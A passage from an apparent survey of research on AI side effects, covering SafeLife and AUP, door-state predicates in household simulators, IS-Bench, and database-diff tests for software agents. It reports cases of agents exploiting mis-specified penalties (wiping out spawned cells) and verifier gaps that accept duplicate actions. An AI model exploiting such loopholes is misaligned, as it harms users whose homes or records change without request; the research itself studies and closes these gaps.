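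An autoencoder keeps whatever helps it rebuild the whole state, so it may lose details that matter to people but contribute very little to the reconstruction. In a picture of a closed door, the gap beside an unengaged latch might cover only a few pixels, so a network could rebuild the picture well without preserving the gap. The MuJoCo networks did not have this problem, since the simulator gave them the position and velocity of every joint.

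Lindner and colleagues also mention that the networks that run time backwards were hard to train, so the simulated pasts covered no more than about ten steps. The method also assumes that one person arranged the world. In a shared house, a window may be half open because one person wanted it open and another wanted it shut, and the robot would wrongly infer that somebody liked it half open.

### Learning a penalty after the damage

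The 2022 work by Saisubramanian and colleagues assumes that the designer overlooked side effects, so the robot's model contains what it needs for the task but no information about them. Once at work, the robot collects feedback, learns to predict a penalty for each action, and makes a new plan.

The robot puts the task ahead of the penalty, instead of subtracting the penalty from the task reward. It first finds the highest task reward it can get. It then looks for the plan with the smallest penalty among those that give up no more than a fixed amount of that reward, called the *slack*. If the reward is minus the number of steps, the slack is a number of extra steps, which is easier for a user to judge than the weight λ.

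An algorithm can also calculate how much slack the robot needs. It solves the task once with all actions available and again with every harmful action removed, then takes the difference. If the robot needs 20 pushes to move a box across a rug and 23 to move the box around it, the necessary slack is 3. A user who would accept a delay of two steps but not three can set the slack to 2, and the robot will cross the rug. However, the robot will use all its slack even for a very small reduction in harm.

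Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of human feedback:

| Feedback | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | Gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | People can seldom give an exact figure |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects randomly chosen actions | Mild and severe harm look the same, or mild harm goes unreported |
| Corrections | Watches the robot, stops it and names a better action | Somebody has to watch all the time |
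| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task acceptably | The robot learns nothing about places the person didn't visit |

The robot could also explore in a simulator that reported penalties. In each case, a *random forest*, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, used the answers to predict feedback for actions where the robot had none.

The researchers used two simulated worlds, each a grid of 15 by 15 cells. In one, a robot pushes a box and receives a penalty of 5 or 10 for pushing it over certain surfaces. In the other, a car that drives fast through a puddle splashes water, and the penalty is 10 if a pedestrian is near and 5 otherwise. Driving slowly avoids the splash but has a cost of 2 per move instead of 1.

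Corrections needed the fewest answers to reduce the harm. Random queries and strict approval, in which the person rejects every harmful action, greatly reduced it after 500 answers. Demonstrations did not always help, even when the robot saw more of them. Where the robot could avoid harm altogether, the slack it needed was typically within 15 per cent of the task's expected cost.

Five hundred answers is a lot to ask of a household. Zhang and colleagues' robot asked far fewer questions, but its model already included which carpets each route would dirty. The robot with the incomplete model has to learn this from feedback, and it may damage some rugs while learning.

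### When the description lacks the rug

In the box world, the random forest predicted the penalty from two features, whether the robot was pushing the box and what kind of surface it was on. Saisubramanian and colleagues then removed the surface feature, since a designer thinking only about the task could easily have left it out. In the driving world, they removed the features for puddles and pedestrians and kept only the car's speed. The robot became worse at avoiding harm in both worlds. The feedback it received now appeared contradictory, because the same action in what looked like the same state was sometimes harmful and sometimes harmless.

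In the earlier example, the box needs 20 pushes to cross the rug or 23 to go round it. Suppose one push in five during training was on a rug and had a penalty of 10, while the others had none. Without the surface feature, the robot can do no better than predict the average penalty of 2 for every push. It then expects a penalty of 40 for crossing the rug and 46 for going round, so the learned penalty favours crossing. More answers would only make the robot more certain that the average was 2. Giving it the coordinates of each cell would help in this room, but only while the rug stayed in the same place.

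More feedback can make a learning method perform worse when it lacks a relevant feature. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports tests in which 500 simulated people each taught a robot arm a task with one demonstration and ten preferences. The task depended on three features. When an existing learning method had only two of them, its performance fell as the people gave more preferences, because it interpreted their answers as being about those two features.

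Any plan to list a few features and let people correct the robot later has a serious problem if the list omits a necessary feature. Feedback can supply the weight of a feature on the list, but if the feature is missing, the robot will attribute the person's complaint to something else.

### Changing the room instead of the robot

The second method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, environment shaping, does not require the robot to have the missing feature. The robot shows a person several examples of how it does the task. The person estimates the harm and chooses the modification that has the greatest value:

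value = reduction in penalty − cost of the modification

The robot then makes a new plan for the modified room. If it can no longer do the task well enough, the person undoes the modification and tries another. In the box world, removing a rug costs 0.4 per unit of area, and covering it with a protective sheet costs 0.2. If the rug covers ten units and either change would prevent a penalty of 5, removing it has a net value of 1 and covering it has a net value of 3, so the person covers it. Shaping can also prevent harm that no plan could avoid, for example when the rug covers the whole floor.

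In the box world, the simulated person saw at most five examples of the robot's behaviour, then chose one of 24 modifications that prevented all the harm. A robot that learned from feedback in the same test could not prevent the harm, partly because its state had no feature for the rug. In a driving world with potholes, shaping prevented all the harm after ten examples when the person could test every modification, but only reduced it when the person could test just four.

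Here it is the person who knows about rugs, and the researchers specified the 24 modifications in advance, based on the side effects the user wants to prevent. Each modification may also cause problems later, since a sheet that suits a robot pushing boxes could trip a person or get in another robot's way.

### SafeLife and its cells

These experiments all used small worlds with a few planned accidents. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger world in which most accidents arise from the world's own rules. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, so a single change can spread a long way.

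The agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. It earns three points for each living cell it adds in a blue area and one for each red cell it removes, then has to reach an exit. The task reward does not depend on the green patterns, many of them fragile, that lie in or near the agent's path. Some levels also have *spawners*, which create yellow cells at random. The benchmark has 100 computer-generated levels for each type of task, on grids of 26 by 26 cells. Even with only two values per cell, a grid this size would have more than 10²⁰³ possible states.

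The side-effect score compares the grid after the agent has acted with the grid as it would have been without the agent. Since spawners are random, one state of each won't do. The program runs the level for the same length of time with and without the agent, then records the next 1,000 states in each case. For each type of cell, it calculates how often that type occupied each location. It then finds the least work needed to turn one of these distributions into the other, as though moving heaps of earth. Moving a cell by n squares counts as

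distance = tanh(n / 5)

which is 0.20 for one square and 0.96 for ten. Creating or destroying a cell counts as 1.

A designer chose this decomposition by hand. It handles random movement well, because two chaotic regions of similar density get similar distributions. For the same reason, it would be a poor measure in a library. If all books were one cell type, a robot could shuffle them all and the score would be zero, because every shelf would be as full as before. Wainwright and Eckersley call the measure a heuristic for SafeLife, not a general definition of side effects. The safety score covers only green cells, because the designers knew that green patterns were fragile and yellow ones would grow back.

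They also insisted that nobody should train an agent on this score, because an agent trained to leave green cells alone would pass the test without learning to avoid side effects in general. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used a signal that SafeLife provides during training to teach a separate safety agent, then tested the result on levels that neither agent had seen, which is a fair test of whether caution carries over. But the signal still came from a program that could compare every cell exactly.

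Wainwright and Eckersley trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. They also penalised some agents for each cell that differed from its starting value. The table shows results for the task of removing red cells, with damage given as a share of the maximum possible.

| Level | Penalty per cell | Share of task done | Damage to green cells | Damage to yellow cells |
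|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | none present |
| Without spawners | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | none present |
| Without spawners | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | none present |
| With spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| With spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| With spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, the penalty made the agent somewhat safer but worse at its task. With spawners, a penalty of 0.5 led the agent to wipe out nearly all the yellow cells, because each new cell was a departure from the starting state. A penalty of 1.5 made the agent almost useless. In levels where it only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64 per cent to 6.7 per cent without making it any safer.

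### One auxiliary reward that nobody chose

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, NeurIPS 2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife. AUP penalises an agent for changing how much auxiliary reward it could earn. In the small grids used in 2019, the auxiliary rewards were random numbers, one for each state. In SafeLife, an agent could hardly learn such rewards because it almost never sees the same state twice.

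The researchers therefore used a learned auxiliary reward. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded its view of the surrounding 25 by 25 cells. An autoencoder learned to compress each view into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could earn after each action. In the remaining 3.9 million steps, it learned the task with the AUP penalty. The researchers did not choose what the number should represent or tell the agent that green cells mattered.

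They compared this agent with four others. Two learned the task without a penalty, one with PPO and the other with DQN, another standard method. The third used AUP with a random formula in place of the autoencoder. The fourth incurred a "naive" penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. The table compares AUP and the naive penalty with PPO.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward | Naive penalty |
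|---|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, easy | 28% | higher than PPO's | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Removing cells, easy | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Creating cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Creating cells, with spawners | 39% | 111% of PPO's | usually no reward |

AUP did best in the level with spawners, where the naive penalty failed. This comparison matters most for a house, where things change without the robot's involvement. In the three still worlds, the naive penalty had fewer side effects than AUP in two tasks and did about as well in the third, which is unsurprising, since the agent caused nearly every change there. The random formula cut side effects by 48 per cent in the level with spawners but achieved little elsewhere, so the autoencoder usually helped.

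The researchers had expected to need more than one auxiliary reward. They suggest, as with the 2019 grids, that abilities are linked, so losing a pattern will affect the agent's ability to achieve almost any single goal. The results of a second experiment, on the easy creation task, do not fit this explanation very well.

| Auxiliary rewards | Side-effect score | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (PPO) | 4.25 | 31.4 |
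| 1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 1.27 | 0.2 |

Adding more auxiliary rewards made the agent perform worse. With four, it did more damage and earned much less, and with eight it hardly did the task at all. This should not have happened if every auxiliary reward reflected the same losses. The result surprised Turner and colleagues, who could not explain it. Performance was also sensitive to the penalty weight. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the task reward from 30.9 to 12.1, and at 5 the agent stopped moving.

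In this second experiment, AUP with its usual settings had about half of PPO's side effects, whereas in the first experiment on the same task it had 28 per cent of them, so the size of the benefit seems to vary a good deal between runs. Disturbing one green pattern adds roughly 4 to the side-effect score, so AUP reduced the damage from about one pattern per episode to about half a pattern.

The main experiments tested each agent on the eight levels it had trained on. When the researchers gave the agents a new level in every episode, PPO scored 5.04 for side effects, and the best AUP setting that kept the same task reward scored 3.95. I give this 22 per cent reduction more weight than the larger reductions in the main experiments, because a robot will rarely work in a house where it has already practised for millions of steps.

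### Larger worlds with exact cells

SafeLife lacks several simplifications of earlier grid worlds. Its levels are random, and its side effects are numerous, often delayed, and not individually planned by the designers. AUP reduced these side effects without a list of protected features, which none of the methods based on locked features or learned weights could do.

The agent's view of the world was still exact, however. Every cell had one of a fixed set of types, with no intermediate states like that of a partly open door, and the program passed those types to the agent without error. The autoencoder compressed a description that already separated green cells from yellow ones and crates from walls. Turner and colleagues note that they had not tested AUP where an agent can observe only part of what matters, or in SafeLife's harder removal and navigation levels.

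The scoring also depended on the simulator. The program ran the same level again without the agent to find out what the agent had changed. A researcher cannot rerun the same afternoon in a real house with the robot switched off, so they would have to estimate what would have happened without it.

Later papers extended parts of this work. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) deals with harm that depends on a sequence of actions. For example, a robot may borrow either of two spare keys without harm, but not both. The feedback method of Saisubramanian and colleagues can learn a penalty for such harm only if the penalty can be divided among the separate actions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) measures an action's side effects as the average loss in the values of imagined situations,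 compared with doing nothing at that step.

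## How household simulators and robots decide that a door is open, 2017–2026

A grid world needs no rule for deciding whether a door is open, because the program stores the door's state. MiniGrid's *Open* describes a task in which an agent has to open a door of a given colour. The program stores each tile as three numbers that represent the object, its colour and its state, and a single "toggle" action opens or closes a door.

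Simulated houses have doors that move on hinges, so their builders had to write the rule TurnTrout asked about in 2018, one for deciding when a door is open. They wrote it mainly to set up household tasks and check whether a robot had finished them. Their choices show how much work such a feature takes and which changes it misses.

### From a hinge to a yes or no

*AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simulator with 120 nearly photorealistic rooms, which artists built by hand from reference photographs. An agent can open the microwave, slice the bread or turn on the tap. According to the simulator's documentation (*Object State Changes*), every object that can open has an *openness* between 0 (completely closed) and 1 (completely open), which the agent can set to any value. The simulator also reports whether the object is open, as a true-or-false value that is false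 only if the openness is exactly 0.

A rule this strict works because a program sets the door's openness. The command to close a door sets that value to exactly 0. If the door hits something while closing, the command fails and the simulator returns the door to its last position. A sensor on a real hinge would almost never read exactly 0.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *iGibson 2.0*, allowed a margin. Their simulator counts a joint as open if

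q > q_lower + 0.05 × (q_upper − q_lower)

where q is the joint's position, and q_lower and q_upper are the ends of its range. In other words, a door is open once it has moved more than 5 per cent of the way. Somebody has to mark which joints count, so that a microwave's door does and its buttons don't. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BEHAVIOR-1K*, kept the 5 per cent rule in a larger successor called OmniGibson.

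SECORO Lab's robotics tutorial *Modelling Door States* describes a door that is fully closed at 0 radians and fully open at 1.7, or about 97 degrees. With a threshold of 5 per cent of that range, the door would count as closed up to 4.9 degrees, which leaves a gap of 6.8 cm if the door is 80 cm wide. A cat that needs 8 cm could not get through, but the gap would be too wide for a fire door. Because the threshold is a share of the range, the same door on a hinge that turns 180 degrees would count as closed up to 9 degrees.

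| Angle | Gap | AI2-THOR's rule | 5 per cent rule, range of 97° | 5 per cent rule, range of 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | closed | closed | closed |
| 1° | 1.4 cm | open | closed | closed |
| 5° | 7.0 cm | open | open | closed |
| 8° | 11.2 cm | open | open | closed |
| 10° | 13.9 cm | open | open | open |

No version of the rule shows whether a closed door is latched or locked.

In the BEHAVIOR-1K team's previous benchmark, a single cut-off separated "not open" from "open", so opening a window by a crack could complete the task, although few people would call such a window open. The team called this change "sudden and arbitrary" and switched to two predicates, *open* and *closed*, which can both be false. If someone defining a task writes "not open", the software substitutes "closed", on the assumption that they want the window properly shut. The team decided against continuous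 values because these were hard to explain to lay people and perhaps unnecessary for household tasks.

This works well for a named task, because the robot keeps going until the window is clearly open or clearly closed. It is less useful for detecting side effects. If "closed" means below 5 per cent and "open" means above 50, a robot could push a door from 10 per cent to 45 without changing either predicate. The software also may not keep the two predicates separate everywhere. BEHAVIOR's *open_state* source code stores one value for each object, true for open and false for closed.

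The simulator described in the BEHAVIOR-1K paper also uses this rule to set up a room before a task begins. If the task needs a door that is not open, the simulator picks a random position between fully shut and the threshold, so the 97-degree door would start about 2.4 degrees ajar on average. If a robot then pushed the door shut or nudged it to 4 degrees, the predicate's value would not change.

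### Who decides what can open

These simulators track quantities such as an object's temperature and use them to calculate predicates such as whether the object is frozen. Both papers call the tracked quantities "object states".

| System | Object states | Predicates | Who assigned them to objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGibson 2.0 | 14 | 19 | crowdworkers for kinds of object, with further labels for each model |
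| BEHAVIOR-1K | 16 | 29 | crowdworkers, students, researchers and the language model GPT-3 |

BEHAVIOR's current documentation, *Object States*, lists 34 states, including both predicates such as "open" and quantities such as temperature. AI2-THOR has eight kinds of change: an object can become open, broken, cooked, sliced, switched on, dirty, filled or used up. AI2-THOR's *Object Types*, which documents version 2.1.0, covers 115 types of object and gives each its own set of properties.

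Every predicate needs a threshold, and some thresholds changed from one simulator to the next. In iGibson 2.0 a towel is soaked after absorbing a single droplet, while in BEHAVIOR-1K it has to absorb more than 50 particles of liquid. For cooking, the researchers set a separate temperature for each food, such as 58 °C for squash and 74 °C for a chicken leg. Doors, drawers and windows share the 5 per cent threshold. A designer could give fire doors their own threshold, but would first have to know which doors were fire doors.

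To decide which objects can open at all, human annotators went through BEHAVIOR-1K's 2,964 basic kinds of object and marked those "designed to be opened". They also marked those that would break if dropped. GPT-3 answered similar questions for eight other properties, such as whether an object can be cooked, after tests on a sample showed error rates below 10 per cent. The team labelled objects regardless of what any particular task needed, as a measure of side effects would also require.

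Five experienced annotators then checked a subset and found the human labels 99.0 per cent accurate and GPT-3's 98.8 per cent. But most objects lack most properties, so a labeller who often answers "no" will usually be right. The paper reports that about 3 per cent of the properties people assigned were wrong, and gives their labels an F1 score of 0.912. This score combines the share of assigned properties that were right with the share of true properties that were found. These figures imply that people missed about 14 per cent of the properties that objects had. The same calculation gives about 11 per cent for GPT-3.

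A missing property does little harm in a task benchmark, because task writers can use only the properties that exist. But under a general ban on unrequested change, each missing property leaves a kind of change that the ban doesn't cover. If nobody marked a jewellery box as openable, the robot can leave it open without violating the ban.

### Changes that leave no trace

The predicates also miss some changes to objects that people have labelled correctly. An object counts as open if any of its joints is open. If one drawer of a five-drawer chest is open when the robot arrives, the robot can pull out the other four and the chest still counts as open. The rule is stricter for objects whose joints can switch position. According to a comment in an older version of the BEHAVIOR code, such an object counts as open only if it is open "from all of its sides".

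A designer could avoid the problem with the drawers by comparing joint positions directly, since the simulator stores them, but would again have to decide how much movement matters.

Other changes never enter the records. In the first version of AI2-THOR, a sticky note on the fridge was only decoration, and the simulator left such objects out of the data it sent to the agent's program. If a robot had knocked the note behind the fridge, the data would not have shown it. According to the current documentation, when a full mug tips over, the liquid disappears instead of forming a puddle, so the mug changes from filled to empty without any coffee appearing on the carpet.

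In iGibson 2.0, each object has a single temperature, and the researchers thought that in most tasks only food needed one. A hot pan on a wooden table might therefore not change the table's recorded state. OmniGibson gives an object some states only if its 3D model contains the necessary details. For example, a lamp whose model has no marked button has no on-or-off state.

Designers have a practical reason to leave out object states, which take time to update. In a simulated house with 621 objects, BEHAVIOR-1K's simulator ran at 26 steps per second with fluids and cloth switched off, and at 55 with object-state updates switched off too.

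### Predicates learned from pictures

A simulator can look up the angle of a hinge, but a robot usually has to judge it from a camera image. Li and colleagues built some of this difficulty into iGibson 2.0, where agents can't read an object's temperature or wetness and have to infer it from the object's appearance. Appearance can mislead them, because a fish left too long on a hot stove still looks burnt after it has cooled.

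Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can provide predicates without someone writing a rule for each. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that invents predicates as a robot gains experience. The robot plans with these predicates, which combine symbolic rules with neural networks. In five simulated settings, the method needed less experience and handled unfamiliar tasks better than the alternatives, which included planning directly with a vision-language model. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) also uses pretrained vision-language models to learn a symbolic model of the world.

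*ExoPredicator* (2025) shows how such a system chooses its predicates. The researchers ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose candidates, and tell it to invent only a small set of the "most essential" ones. The program then scores subsets of these candidates by how closely the planner's plans resemble successful demonstrations and how little computation the planner needs to find them.

This score has the same drawback as dropping features that do not affect the task reward. If the task is to make coffee, "the curtain is drawn" doesn't help the planner, so the program leaves it out. The robot can then pull down the curtain without registering any change. Liang and colleagues say that an agent's description should bring out what is essential to a task and hide the rest.

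A designer could change the score to favour predicates that people care about, whether or not they help with the task. The model that proposes predicates might be good at suggesting these, since its training data presumably includes many descriptions of houses in which curtains matter. But the program would also need examples of changes that people minded, which demonstrations of successful coffee-making don't contain.

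These results also give little evidence of how often a learned predicate is wrong. Liang and colleagues' main results cover how much experience learning requires, performance on unfamiliar tasks, and how easily people can interpret the predicates, but not an error rate for "the door is open". *ExoPredicator* simplifies the perception problem to focus on learning the model. A robot can complete its task while misreading predicates that the plan does not depend on, so task success would not reveal the errors that matter for side effects.

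### Thirty rules for a safe house

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used OmniGibson's predicates to test whether household agents work safely. The benchmark has 161 scenarios with 388 risks. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o draft safety principles for the simulated homes, then removed those that were very rare or hard to simulate, which left 30 principles.

Each condition in the tests has two forms, a question in English and a predicate that the program can check. For example, "Is the stove turned off?" becomes (not toggled ?stove). A trigger determines when the condition applies. About a quarter of the risks require the agent to do something before a dangerous step, such as wiping a stained plate before putting an apple on it. The others require it to do something afterwards, such as turning off the stove.

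Two of the principles each give a reason for closing a particular kind of door. An agent that opens a cabinet has to close it so that nobody walks into the door, and an agent that opens a refrigerator has to close it to save electricity and keep the food fresh. Both principles resemble Weld and Etzioni's restore command.

The agent chooses from 18 ready-made skills, such as OPEN and CLOSE, and the simulator carries them out, so the agent never has to decide how far to push the door. Nine of the 30 principles, including drying a wet floor and storing sharp tools safely, have no predicate. Lu and colleagues also found "the door should be closed gently" hard to formalise. For these rules, they checked only whether the agent mentioned the risk before it began, using a language model as the judge.

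Checking during the task catches mistakes that a final inspection would miss. If the agent puts the apple on the dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the final scene looks fine. Zhang and colleagues' safety constraint guards against the same mistake.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that four models completed, and the percentage they completed without breaking any of the conditions, under three kinds of instruction.

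| Model | Completed, with a general safety reminder | Completed safely, with a general reminder | Completed safely, when told to identify risks first | Completed safely, when given the exact conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 42.5 | 52.5 | 58.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 38.8 | 33.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5 | 27.3 | 29.8 | 45.3 |

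All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do much better, so the pattern is more informative than the scores. GPT-4o satisfied 91 per cent of the conditions that applied when given the exact conditions, compared with 62 per cent when given only a general reminder. So the models could mostly follow a list of conditions, but often failed to work out the conditions themselves. When asked to identify the risks first, they satisfied more conditions but completed fewer tasks on average.

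The models were also much better at restoring things after a step than at detecting hazards before one. With the general reminder, GPT-4o satisfied 82 per cent of the conditions that applied after a step, but only 17 per cent of those that applied before one. Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent can often handle the first kind by reading the list of its own past actions. For example, an agent that has opened the fridge should close it. The second kind depends on seeing that the plate is dirty or that there is a bottle of oil on the stove.

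Marking the position of each visible object in the image raised the share of risks the models identified by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Captions the models wrote themselves did not help and sometimes made the results worse, probably because a general description leaves out the details that make a scene dangerous.

IS-Bench tests whether agents handle known hazards, not whether they avoid unrequested changes. An agent loses no points for moving the family photographs to another room if no condition mentions them. Some scenarios even require changes that nobody requested. The researchers deliberately put the bottle of oil on the stove, and the agent is supposed to move it before cooking. A robot that changes only what it has permission to change would fail that test unless it asked first.

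The simulator also contains no people, so only the agent changes anything. This removes clinginess, a problem that a robot in a real home would face. Lu and colleagues list four other safety benchmarks for household agents, with between 380 and 2,636 test cases. They say none of these checks the agent at each step or includes risks that appear only after the agent starts acting.

### Two hundred features and a camera

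A fixed threshold is often good enough for a named task. A robot asked to close the fridge has one predicate to check, and it can push the door again if the result is unclear. If the robot must also avoid all unrequested changes, it has to check everything else too, and most of those checks concern objects that nobody has touched.

Suppose the robot checks 200 two-valued features and reads each correctly 99 per cent of the time. This accuracy is an assumption, chosen to be fairly generous. The robot can then expect

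200 × 0.01 = 2 wrong readings per check

If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 readings are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If the starting values also came from the camera, an error in either reading can look like a change, and the expected number of false changes rises to about 4.

The table shows the chance of at least one wrong reading for each of three houses. The first has 12 features to check, and the last has five features for each of 621 objects, the same number of objects as in the simulated house above.

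| Features | 99% accuracy | 99.9% accuracy | 99.99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| 3,105 | almost 100% | 96% | 27% |

Relations between objects would make these figures worse.

Most of the alarms would be false. If the robot makes one unwanted change in every 20 checks, then 100 checks produce about 5 true alarms and 200 false ones. A person who went to look each time would find something wrong about once in 41 visits, and would probably soon stop going.

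Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, a single false alarm could make the robot conclude that it was already in a forbidden state. With a penalty, one false alarm matters less, but repeated ones can favor shorter routes. If the robot loses 1 point for each changed feature at every step, and two features falsely appear changed at each step, it loses about 10 points for a detour of five extra steps. A robot trained this way could learn to walk across the carpet instead, because it would lose fewer points for dirtying the carpet than for taking the detour.

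One repair is for the robot to read each feature three times and take the majority, which cuts the 2 expected errors to 0.06 if the errors are independent. Often the errors won't be independent. A reflection on a glass door will probably spoil all three pictures, and a door almost exactly at the threshold will remain hard to classify however often the robot looks.

BEHAVIOR-1K's separate predicates for open and closed could help with doors of that kind. If the robot reports a change only when a door goes from clearly closed to clearly open, small errors near one threshold no longer trigger a report. However, the robot can then leave the door anywhere between the two thresholds without reporting it.

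A more effective fix is to check fewer features. The results from IS-Bench suggest that agents deal fairly well with what they know they have done, so a robot could keep a log of its actions and check only what those actions should have affected. If each check covered 12 features instead of 200, there would be about one wrong reading every eight checks on average. The robot would catch a fridge it had opened and not closed, but it would miss a vase its elbow had knocked off a shelf on the way there, because the log would record only that it had crossed the kitchen.

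## Software agents whose surroundings are recorded as data, 2024–2026

A software agent works among emails, files and calendar entries, which a computer already stores as exact values, whereas a robot needs a camera to find out whether a vase is still on its shelf. A program can copy these records before and after a task and list every difference, including changes the agent made by accident. Weld and Etzioni's planner already protected files in such an environment. Today's software agents are mostly language models that operate other programs through APIs, the commands that one program offers to another.

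### AppWorld and its tests

AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify. According to *AppWorld Challenge*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton, the apps have 457 APIs and hold the data of about 100 simulated people. *ProST* (2025) reports that AppWorld has 750 tasks in 250 scenarios, and that a program checks the final database against hand-written assertions.

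These assertions cover both what the agent should change and what it should leave alone. In one task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. Abrich (2026) describes the tests for this task in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*. They check which database tables changed, check that the agent did not edit or delete any earlier request, and match each new request to a coworker who owes money. The task writer therefore specifies the permitted changes, first by table and then by record.

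Abrich introduced mistakes into correct runs of 48 AppWorld tasks and checked whether the tests caught them. The tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. But in two of the 16 task templates, they accepted a run that did the task correctly and then repeated its last step, for example by sending one coworker a second payment request, because no test counted the new records. Adding a count to each template fixed the problem without rejecting any correct run. The results show that task authors can specify the requested change carefully and still leave gaps in the rest of the specification, the part that Abrich connects with the frame problem. They don't show how often such errors by agents go undetected, because Abrich designed the mistakes after reading the tests.

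The best early agent on AppWorld's harder test set, which used GPT-4o, completed 30.2 per cent of tasks. Scores have since risen a lot. In the public results collected in Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*, the best of eight entries, Qwen3-14B, passes 73 per cent of tasks, compared with 27 per cent for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Wizwand's *Task and Scenario Goal Completion on AppWorld normal (test)* lists 91.2 per cent on the easier test set for a method from March 2026, though this is weaker evidence because Wizwand is an aggregator. The three sources use different selections of tasks, so they are better evidence that scores rose than of how much. They also don't separate failures caused by side effects from unfinished tasks.

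### Required, permitted and extra changes

Let R be the changes that a task requires, A the changes that the agent made, and P any other changes that the task's author permits. A lenient test asks only whether the agent made every required change:

R ⊆ A

*Δτ-Bench* (2026) defines success in this way, so an agent can pass after deleting an unrelated record. A strict test adds a second condition, that every change the agent made was either required or permitted:

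R ⊆ A and A ⊆ R ∪ P

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies the strict test to 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Its program compares each table before and after the task, matches rows by their identifiers, and sorts the differences into added, deleted and modified rows. Each difference must match an assertion or involve only fields that the program ignores, such as the time of the last update. Otherwise the agent gets no points, no matter how much of the task it did correctly. Of nine models tested without API documentation, DeepSeek-v3.2 passed the most tasks (76 per cent) and Llama 4 Scout the fewest (29 per cent).

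An older benchmark, τ-bench (2024), compares the final database with a target state in simulations of a shop and an airline. Pysklo and colleagues object that it checks only the target and overlooks unrelated changes. That would be true if it compared only selected records, but comparing whole databases would expose any extra change. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) also uses a target state, for 507 business cases such as returned goods and insurance claims, and flags duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

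*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) also grades the damage. Each task's author declares which changes are legitimate and how severe the others are, giving a dollar amount where the database contains prices. A wrong result within the agent's authority counts as a failed task, while an irreversible change outside that authority counts as damage.

### Cancelling a meeting

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Cancel Thursday's budget review." The agent cancels it and emails the five people due to attend. Comparing the records from before and after would show eight differences.

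| Record | Before | After | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the meeting | confirmed | cancelled | 1 |
| Time of the meeting's last update | Monday 09:12 | Wednesday 14:05 | 1 |
| Activity log | 8,211 lines | 8,212 lines | 1 |
| Sent messages | none about the meeting | one to each of five people | 5 |

The user literally asked for only the first difference. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, because if a designer penalised all the others equally, the five emails would be penalised more than cancelling a second, unrelated meeting without telling anyone, which would add only three differences (a status, a timestamp and a log line).

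The timestamp is the easiest case because any edit changes it. A program can find such fields automatically. Khurdi ran the same actions repeatedly from the same starting data and found that only the columns recording clock times varied. The log line appears in every run, so it needs a separate rule. The agent should be allowed to cause a new line but not to edit or delete old ones, because that could hide what it had done.

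The emails are harder to judge. Pysklo and colleagues treat a service's internal notifications as irrelevant and leave them out of their copies. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a benchmark in which an agent needs the user's permission for every email it sends. In one example, an agent that moves a meeting commits a violation by sending outside partners invitations the user didn't request. Both policies are defensible for the budget review. Without an email, five people may turn up to an empty room, but the user may have wanted to phone a client before any email went out.

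A workable list for this task might be:

- *Required:* the status of the budget review changes from "confirmed" to "cancelled".
- *Ignored:* the time of its last update.
- *Permitted:* one new log line about the budget review.
- *Permitted only if the user wants people told:* one new message to each of the five attendees.
- *Forbidden:* everything else.

If the fourth line allowed "messages to attendees" without giving a number, it would permit an agent to send each attendee ten copies. Abrich found the same kind of gap in AppWorld.

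Side effects are easier to define in a database than in a house. In a house, a change that nobody thought of has no feature, so the robot can make it freely. A database already lists its own tables and fields, so the test writer has to list only the allowed changes, and any other change fails the test. If the writer forgets that cancelling a meeting also releases the meeting room, an agent that did nothing wrong will fail, and the writer will probably notice and correct the list.

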